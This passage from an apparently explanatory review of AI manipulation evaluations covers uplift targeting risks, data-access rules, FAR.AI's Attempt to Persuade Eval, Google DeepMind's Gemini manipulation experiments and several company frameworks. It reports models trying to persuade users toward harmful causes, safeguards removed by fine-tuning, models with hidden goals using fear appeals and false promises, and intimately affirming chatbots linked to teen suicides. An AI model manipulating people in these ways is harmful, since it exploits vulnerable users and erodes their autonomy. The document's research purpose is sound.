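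Case reports can help researchers decide what to study. Kim and colleagues mention widely publicized cases in which adolescents died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and describe the language in the transcripts as intimate and highly affirming. Such cases can't establish how often chatbots cause harm, or even that a chatbot caused the harm in a particular case. But they give researchers a reason to study long, intimate conversations, which a ten-minute chat with a paid participant can't reproduce. Drug regulators use reports of suspected side effects in much the same way. A developer could search its logs for similar conversations, then randomly test whether interrupting them or referring users to human help improves users' outcomes.

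### When a map of susceptible people becomes a targeting list

Someone could use the same uplift model to choose whom to protect from manipulation or whom to manipulate. In the earlier Qini curve example, the quarter of people with the highest scores produced half of the extra signatures. Contacting only them would produce twice as many extra signatures per conversation as contacting people at random. The saving matters most when starting conversations is the main expense, as it is for campaigns and many fraudsters.

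Warnings may not offer much protection. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements tailored to people's personalities, and the tailored advertisements kept a persuasive advantage. In the iPhone experiment, Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and this made no significant difference to their preferences.

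The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. Researchers using an uplift model might find that some people are easier to manipulate for another reason, such as knowing little about pensions, and the prohibition may not cover that.

The danger from existing data is probably limited, because studies so far have found few reliable differences between people and would be a poor guide to who is easiest to manipulate. But the risk will grow as evaluators follow the advice to recruit more people and record more about them, so they should set rules before their data becomes a good guide.

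### Rules for access and publication

For the expert-human study, Hackenburg and colleagues published their code, 24 example conversations and enough data to reproduce their results. They withheld the other transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, because transcripts often contain personal data and could be used, together with the measured changes in opinion, to train more persuasive models.

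That policy makes it harder to build a better persuader but not necessarily harder to find susceptible people. Fitting an uplift model requires only data on people's characteristics, the groups they were randomly assigned to and their outcomes. Other researchers need the same data to reproduce the subgroup results. The table lists stricter rules that would suit larger tests.

| Material | Who should have access | Reason |
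|---|---|---|
| Design, average effects and dropout | Everyone | Outsiders need these to judge whether a model is safe |
| Effects in a few broad groups, with confidence intervals | Everyone | Users and carers need to know who is at risk |
| Records of individual participants | Approved researchers, on a secure system | Anyone could use them to train an uplift model |
| Transcripts linked to outcomes | Approved researchers, on a secure system | They contain personal data and can train a persuasive model |
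| Trained uplift models and individual scores | Independent auditors, for the length of the audit | They are ready-made targeting tools |

Approved researchers could send their code to the secure system and receive only the results, after someone has checked that these don't reveal too much. A table of effects by age, income, loneliness and diagnosis could reveal too much, because it would itself be a crude uplift model. Publishing that older people are at greater risk would tell fraudsters little, since they already target older people, and it could help families and banks protect them.

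The developer is harder to control than outsiders, because it already has the data and may profit from using it. It should keep uplift scores away from the advertising, sales and user engagement teams, and delete individual scores once the evaluation ends. It also shouldn't use the uplift model to score users who never agreed to take part. Auditors could check this by reviewing which systems have accessed the scores.

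A developer could reasonably use the scores to protect people, for instance by having the chatbot avoid sales pitches with users who score highly. But scores for individuals are unreliable, and the developer would have to keep a list of which users are easily manipulated. When a safeguard is easy to implement, such as a ban on invented deadlines, applying it to everyone avoids both problems.

If tests show that a model manipulates lonely people, its developer has an obvious motive to call the finding too dangerous to publish. An independent body should therefore decide what to withhold, and the developer should still have to disclose that a group is at serious risk and what it is doing to reduce that risk.

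## How current persuasion evaluations measure up

Before releasing a model, a developer can use another model to rate its messages, test whether it will argue for something harmful, have it try to persuade a simulated person, or have it try to persuade real people. Only the last method measures an effect on people. The others are much cheaper and can cover subjects that no ethics committee would allow in an experiment with human participants.

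### Ratings and attempt tests

A rating measures how convincing a message looks to the rater. One model can rate thousands of messages in an afternoon, so developers can use ratings to discard weak prompts before they pay for an experiment. But in the hidden-incentive study by Shen and colleagues, ratings barely tracked changes in belief. Ratings may not match what people say they find persuasive either. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, cite a 2024 study by Durmus and colleagues in which models' scores correlated poorly with human judgments. Ratings also have no holdout group, so they can't show how many readers would have agreed without reading the message.

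An attempt test measures whether a model will try to persuade someone, regardless of whether it would succeed. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the main example, the Attempt to Persuade Eval by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The researchers tell the model under test to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, which range from "cake is better than pie" to encouragement to abduct people for ransom. A second model plays the user. A third scores each of the first model's messages 1 if it contains any attempt to persuade and 0 if it doesn't.

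Many leading models of 2025 tried to persuade when asked, even on harmful topics. GPT-4o refused on only 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful topics, depending on the type of harm. After the researchers trained it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused, even on mass murder and torture. Claude 4 Opus was more cautious but still tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the worst topics.

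An experiment with human participants could not have produced these results, because it would be unethical to try to recruit volunteers into a terrorist group. Kowal and colleagues also argue that a failed attempt at persuasion can still raise doubts or influence someone more vulnerable than the people in a study. The test is also easy to repeat, so developers can use it to check whether a fix worked. After the researchers told Google about the results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme positions over 50 percentage points less often.

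The main limitation is that the test measures whether the model complies with the researchers' request to persuade, so a high score doesn't show that it would push anyone towards violence unprompted. The score also ignores how the model persuades. The third model's instructions, published in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), are to count any attempt to persuade, whether or not the belief is accurate. This hardly matters for terrorism, since there is no acceptable way to recruit people. But it does matter for a disputed vaccine policy, where an honest argument and an invented statistic both score 1.

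The score also doesn't measure how much harm would follow. Suppose one model accepts 30% of harmful requests and persuades 10% of the people it argues with, while another accepts every request but persuades only 2%. Out of 1,000 requests, the model that refuses most of them would persuade 30 people and the other would persuade 20. Refusals may also protect people less than they seem to, because a user can ask again. If a model accepts 30% of requests at random, someone who makes the same request five times has an 83% chance of having it accepted at least once.

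### Simulated listeners

Other researchers measure success, but with a language model in place of the person. Cheng and You base their version on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about how someone who controls information can influence a rational decision-maker. In an invented example, 30% of a shop's second-hand laptops are reliable, and a customer will buy one only if it has at least an even chance of being reliable. Without more information, the customer buys nothing. The shop then announces that it will recommend every reliable laptop and three in seven of the unreliable ones. Out of 100 laptops, it recommends 60, of which 30 are reliable. A recommended laptop therefore has an even chance of being reliable, so the customer is willing to buy any of the 60.

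The customer's average belief has not changed. It is 50% for the 60 recommended laptops and 0% for the other 40, which averages to the original 30%. The theory requires this of any rational listener who knows the sender's rule:

E[μ] = μ₀

Here μ₀ is the listener's belief before the message and μ is the belief after it. People who talk to a persuasive chatbot usually don't know the rule it follows, or even that it has an aim, and their average opinion often moves by ten points or more. The theory therefore leaves out the secrecy that much manipulation depends on.

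In the test, one model (the sender) argues for a claim, and another, Llama 3.1 8B, plays the listener. The score is the value of the listener's position to the sender after the argument, minus its value before. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 scored higher. Cheng and You also trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, by rewarding it when the listener moved toward the position it argued for. Its scores became comparable to those of large models, and the improvement carried over to other simulated listeners.

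Such a test requires only computing time, and developers can repeat it after every change to a model. Researchers can also reset a simulated listener and run it again without the conversation, so they observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same listener.

However, those outcomes were measured on a language model playing the listener. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to review 149 transcripts, and concluded that the direction and size of the listener's changes in position were generally reasonable. But the reviewers were judging someone else's conversation, which doesn't show that they would have changed their own minds. A reasonable listener is a questionable stand-in for a manipulated person. If guilt and invented deadlines work on people but not on Llama, the test will underestimate how manipulative a model can be.

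Developers could test whether simulated listeners respond like people by running the same prompts on the simulation and on a few thousand people. If the prompts that work best on the simulation also work best on people, the simulation can help developers choose which prompts to test next. Without that comparison, a high score on the simulation shows only that one model can persuade another.

### Google DeepMind's human experiments

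The most relevant human evaluation is the one by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, because it was designed to measure manipulation, not just persuasion. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a policy. In finance, they said how they would divide an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, and in health, which of two invented supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first read six cards that favoured one side. The second talked to a model that had a hidden goal of arguing for one side and instructions not to deceive people or invent information. The third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions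 to use manipulative techniques. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and decided whether to take two kinds of action, one of which they believed involved real money.

The paper reports its results as odds ratios, which can be hard to interpret. In finance, for example, 49% of people strengthened a belief with the manipulative model, compared with 17% with the cards. That share is about three times as high, but the odds ratio is 4.76. The table converts the counts in the paper's appendix into the share of people with each outcome.

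| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
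| Invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The study has several strengths. Many persuasion studies measure only beliefs, but this one also offered people a chance to give up part of their pay. It measured manipulative techniques and their results on the same model, and it included a country that most such research leaves out. Akbulut and colleagues also published the counts behind their ratios, so anyone can make a table like this one.

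It costs far more than an attempt test. In the American policy study, the researchers promised each of 1,362 people a $3 bonus, about $4,000 in total, on top of any pay for their time.

### What the cards conceal

The finding that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health depends heavily on how persuasive the cards were. In health, 58% of eligible participants in the card group strengthened their belief, compared with 17% in finance. The health cards looked like reviews by other users, which people may have trusted more than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

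The problem could reverse the ranking of the domains. Among people who talked to the manipulative model, 49% strengthened their belief in finance, 56% in policy and 59% in health. Suppose that 15% would have done so in every domain without any information. The model's full effect would then be 34 points in finance, 41 in policy and 44 in health, the opposite of the published order. The true shares are unknown because no group answered the questions twice without receiving information in between, and they may differ between domains. Adding such a group would be the most useful improvement to the study.

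One-sided cards are still a sensible comparison for a developer who wants to know whether a chatbot is worse than a biased leaflet. But an effect close to zero relative to the cards may only mean that the chatbot and the cards are both persuasive.

The low effect in health may also reflect weaker performance by the model. On a five-point scale, participants rated the knowledge of the model given only a goal at 2.78 in health, compared with 4.32 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on medical topics may have made it repetitive and less engaging. If so, the low effect is better evidence about this version of the model than about how easily people can be persuaded on health.

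### Whether manipulation added anything

This comparison resembles the test of a truthful and an unrestricted model described earlier. The two models here had the same goal, but only one had instructions to manipulate. To check that the instructions worked, the researchers used another language model to check replies for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false promises. They found at least one cue in 30.3% of the manipulative model's replies and 8.8% of the other model's.

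Yet the two models' results differed significantly for only three of the 12 outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make a model more effective, and that evaluators should measure propensity and efficacy separately. The second conclusion is sound, but the evidence on how much manipulation adds to a model's effectiveness is less clear.

First, the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, because they had validated their method only there. None of the policy outcomes differed significantly between the two models. All three significant differences were in finance and health. The largest was in health, where 55% of people changed sides after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 41% after talking to the other model.

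Even that 14-point difference may not come from manipulation. In health, participants also found the manipulative model more knowledgeable (3.32 vs. 2.78) and more helpful (3.16 vs. 2.71). The instruction to manipulate may have made it more talkative and more willing to engage. In policy, where people rated the two models almost equally, the difference was much smaller.

The policy studies were also too small to show that manipulation adds nothing. The share of people who switched sides was between 3 and 4 percentage points higher with the manipulative model (95% confidence interval roughly −3 to 10). A regulator couldn't use this result to rule out an increase of 5 points.

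The contrast between the two models was also weaker than it seems. Participants had at least five rounds of conversation. If cues were scattered at random across five replies, about 84% of conversations with the manipulative model would contain at least one, but so would 37% of conversations with the other model. If having at least one cue in a conversation raised the chance of changing someone's mind by 5 points, the two groups would differ by only about 2.3 points. Real cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so these figures are only illustrative.

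Counting cues is difficult. The language model that did the counting was right in 95% of clear cases. In a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with people's labels only 57% of the time. On a small sample of these hard cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The difference between 30.3% and 8.8% is large enough to show that the instruction worked, but the exact rates are uncertain.

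An ordinary chatbot shouldn't be expected to have a rate of 8.8% either, because that model had a hidden goal. The researchers also ran tests with simulated participants. In these, the model used manipulative cues in 1.9% of replies when it only had to help the user decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. The conditions ranked in the same order as in the human studies, but the rates were more than twice as high, so a developer who relied on simulated users to estimate how often a model manipulates people could be badly wrong.

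### What counted as being moved

Akbulut and colleagues recorded beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 but reduced them to yes-or-no outcomes. Someone who started on the opposite side from the model counted as changing sides if they crossed 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but one from 5 to 45 did not. Someone who started on the model's side had to cover at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so a move from 90 to 95 was enough but one from 52 to 75 was not.

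These rules make the results easy to describe, but they discard most of the information about how far people moved and count people who moved away from the model's position the same as people who didn't move. Reporting the average change as well would solve this without new data.

The actions are also hard to interpret. In the policy studies, the petition always matched the participant's final belief. The paper defines the outcome as signing a petition in line with the model's goal, which suggests that only people who ended up on the model's side could be counted as signing. If so, some of the increase in signing is just the increase in agreement counted again. Offering everyone the petition that the model had argued for, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their petition experiments, would give a clearer answer.

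In finance and health, one of the actions was asking to speak to an adviser. The researchers treat this as a commitment to the chosen fund or supplement. But getting a second opinion is also a good defence against manipulation, so an increase in such requests might be reassuring.

The investment outcome has a similar problem. In Britain and the United States, participants could keep an extra £1 or $1 or invest it in the strategy they had chosen. They learned that the investment would double if the strategy did well, stay the same if it stagnated and lose half its value if it did badly. If the three results were equally likely, each £1 would return £1.17 on average, so the model may have persuaded people to make a good investment. The finance study shows that a model can change what people do with their money, but not that it left them worse off.

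*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, notes that lab behaviour doesn't necessarily predict real-world behaviour. Participants also had to talk to the model, so the study doesn't measure real-world exposure.

### Comparing countries without comparing effects

Akbulut and colleagues conclude from the differences between India and the other two countries that results from one place may not apply to another. Their tests don't show this, although it may well be true. They combined the people in each country who read the cards with those who talked to a model, then compared how often each outcome occurred in each country. This comparison mixes the model's effect with what people in each country would have done anyway.

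In this invented example, a third of the participants in each country read the cards and the rest talk to a model.

| Country | Agree after cards | Agree after model | Agree overall | Model's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 27% | 10 points |
| B | 40% | 50% | 47% | 10 points |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| D | 20% | 50% | 40% | 30 points |

A test of the overall rates would find a difference between A and B, where the model has the same effect, and none between C and D, where the effects are very different.

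The appendices give outcomes by condition and outcomes by country, but not by both, so readers can't work out the model's effect in India. Indian participants were more likely to take the actions in the health and policy studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Perhaps they were more willing to sign petitions and see advisers regardless of what they had read. To find out, researchers would have to calculate the effect in each country and test whether the effects differ.

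Even then, the sample might be too small. The policy studies had about 1,000 participants in India and 1,400 in the United States. For the petition, an experiment of that size can reliably detect a difference between the two countries' effects only if it is about 12 points or more, even when the data from both models is combined. The average effect was about 6 points.

The study provides little information about other groups. The researchers asked about financial knowledge, attitudes to risk and familiarity with AI, which could help predict who is easiest to persuade. But they asked these questions after the conversation, so an uplift model can't safely use the answers. For example, someone who has just been talked into a risky fund may describe themselves as more comfortable with risk.

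### How Google uses the results

The study helps show how evaluation results influence decisions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for severe risks. King says the study's methods are the foundation for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, describes a "critical capability level" that Google calls exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google then has to assess its safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model publicly.

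The definition is largely about efficacy, so Google was right to test the model on people. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The study used information cards for that comparison but didn't include human salespeople or canvassers, who would also be part of that world. The definition doesn't say how large a change is "substantial", and the study's actions involved a few pounds at most. King says the company is exploring how to study higher-stakes situations ethically.

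When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release is less likely to add much risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company follows the same rule, each can justify its release by pointing to the others, and the most careless release becomes the standard for everyone.

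### How OpenAI handles persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the main risks to track before releasing a model, and Cheng and You note that it rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "medium". It dropped the category in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own rules on how people use its models.

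OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a "high" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. That rule can't stop a release over persuasion if persuasion is no longer a category. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI left persuasion out because it considers the harm ordinary and reversible, and that the harm won't stay that way as models improve.

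Manipulation returned in a second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model), but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is exploratory and that monitoring a model after release may work better than evaluating it beforehand.

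Monitoring lets a company look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands run by one political group, while a pre-release test with volunteers can't show who will misuse the model. It also covers real users, including the heavy users and people in crisis whom experiments miss, and may catch harms too rare for any experiment to detect.

But monitoring, like the chatbot logs discussed earlier, can't measure the model's effect unless OpenAI also randomizes something, such as a stricter safeguard. It also begins only after people have been exposed to the model.

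Another difficulty is that OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If a chatbot persuaded 10 million people to waste $100 each, the losses would total $1 billion, but it isn't obvious that this would count as a single incident. Manipulation that does a little harm to many people could therefore fall below the threshold.

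### Anthropic's research and the EU Code of Practice

In a 2024 Anthropic study, Durmus and colleagues compared arguments written by models and by people on controversial subjects. Cheng and You reuse the data in their simulations. The study is a useful source of test material, but it doesn't show what level of persuasiveness would lead Anthropic to delay a model in 2026.

European rules are more specific about what developers must assess. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must analyse how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is.

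The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires companies to do a full assessment at least before a model goes on the market. They must then keep monitoring the model and run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at set points. Attempt tests and simulated listeners would suit the lighter evaluations, and human experiments could be reserved for the full assessment.

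OpenAI prefers monitoring, but monitoring that starts after release can't replace the assessment that this requirement calls for before release. The company says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but is still at an early stage with manipulation. Its published framework only summarizes what it has prepared for the Code, so the full version may contain more.

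The Code doesn't specify how much weight each kind of evidence should have. At a meeting in July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office discussed how companies could use information about real-world use to complement their pre-release evaluations, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. For manipulation, the two are most useful together, because an experiment before release can show whether a model can change what people do, and data from real use can show how often the opportunity arises.

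The table compares the main types of evaluation, along with three human experiments that show how much designs can differ.

| Evaluation | Randomized control | Real action | Real exposure | Subgroup effects | Manipulation separated from persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness ratings | No | No | No | No | Only if the rater scores techniques |
| Attempt tests | Not needed to measure attempts | No | No | No | No, any attempt counts |
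| Simulated listeners | Yes, but on models | No | No | Only among simulated people | Possible, by changing the sender's rules |
| Google DeepMind's experiments | Yes, against one-sided cards | Partly, small choices that participants believed were real | No | By starting belief, but not by country | Partly, through different instructions |
| Petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes, against a neutral chat | Yes, signatures and money | No | Some, such as existing supporters | No |
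| Kalla's eight-week experiment | Yes, against an ordinary chatbot | No, survey answers | Partly, the subject had to come up naturally | Too small to detect most differences | No |
| Monitoring after release | Only if the company adds a holdout | Sometimes | Yes | Only with a holdout | Can count techniques, but not their effects |
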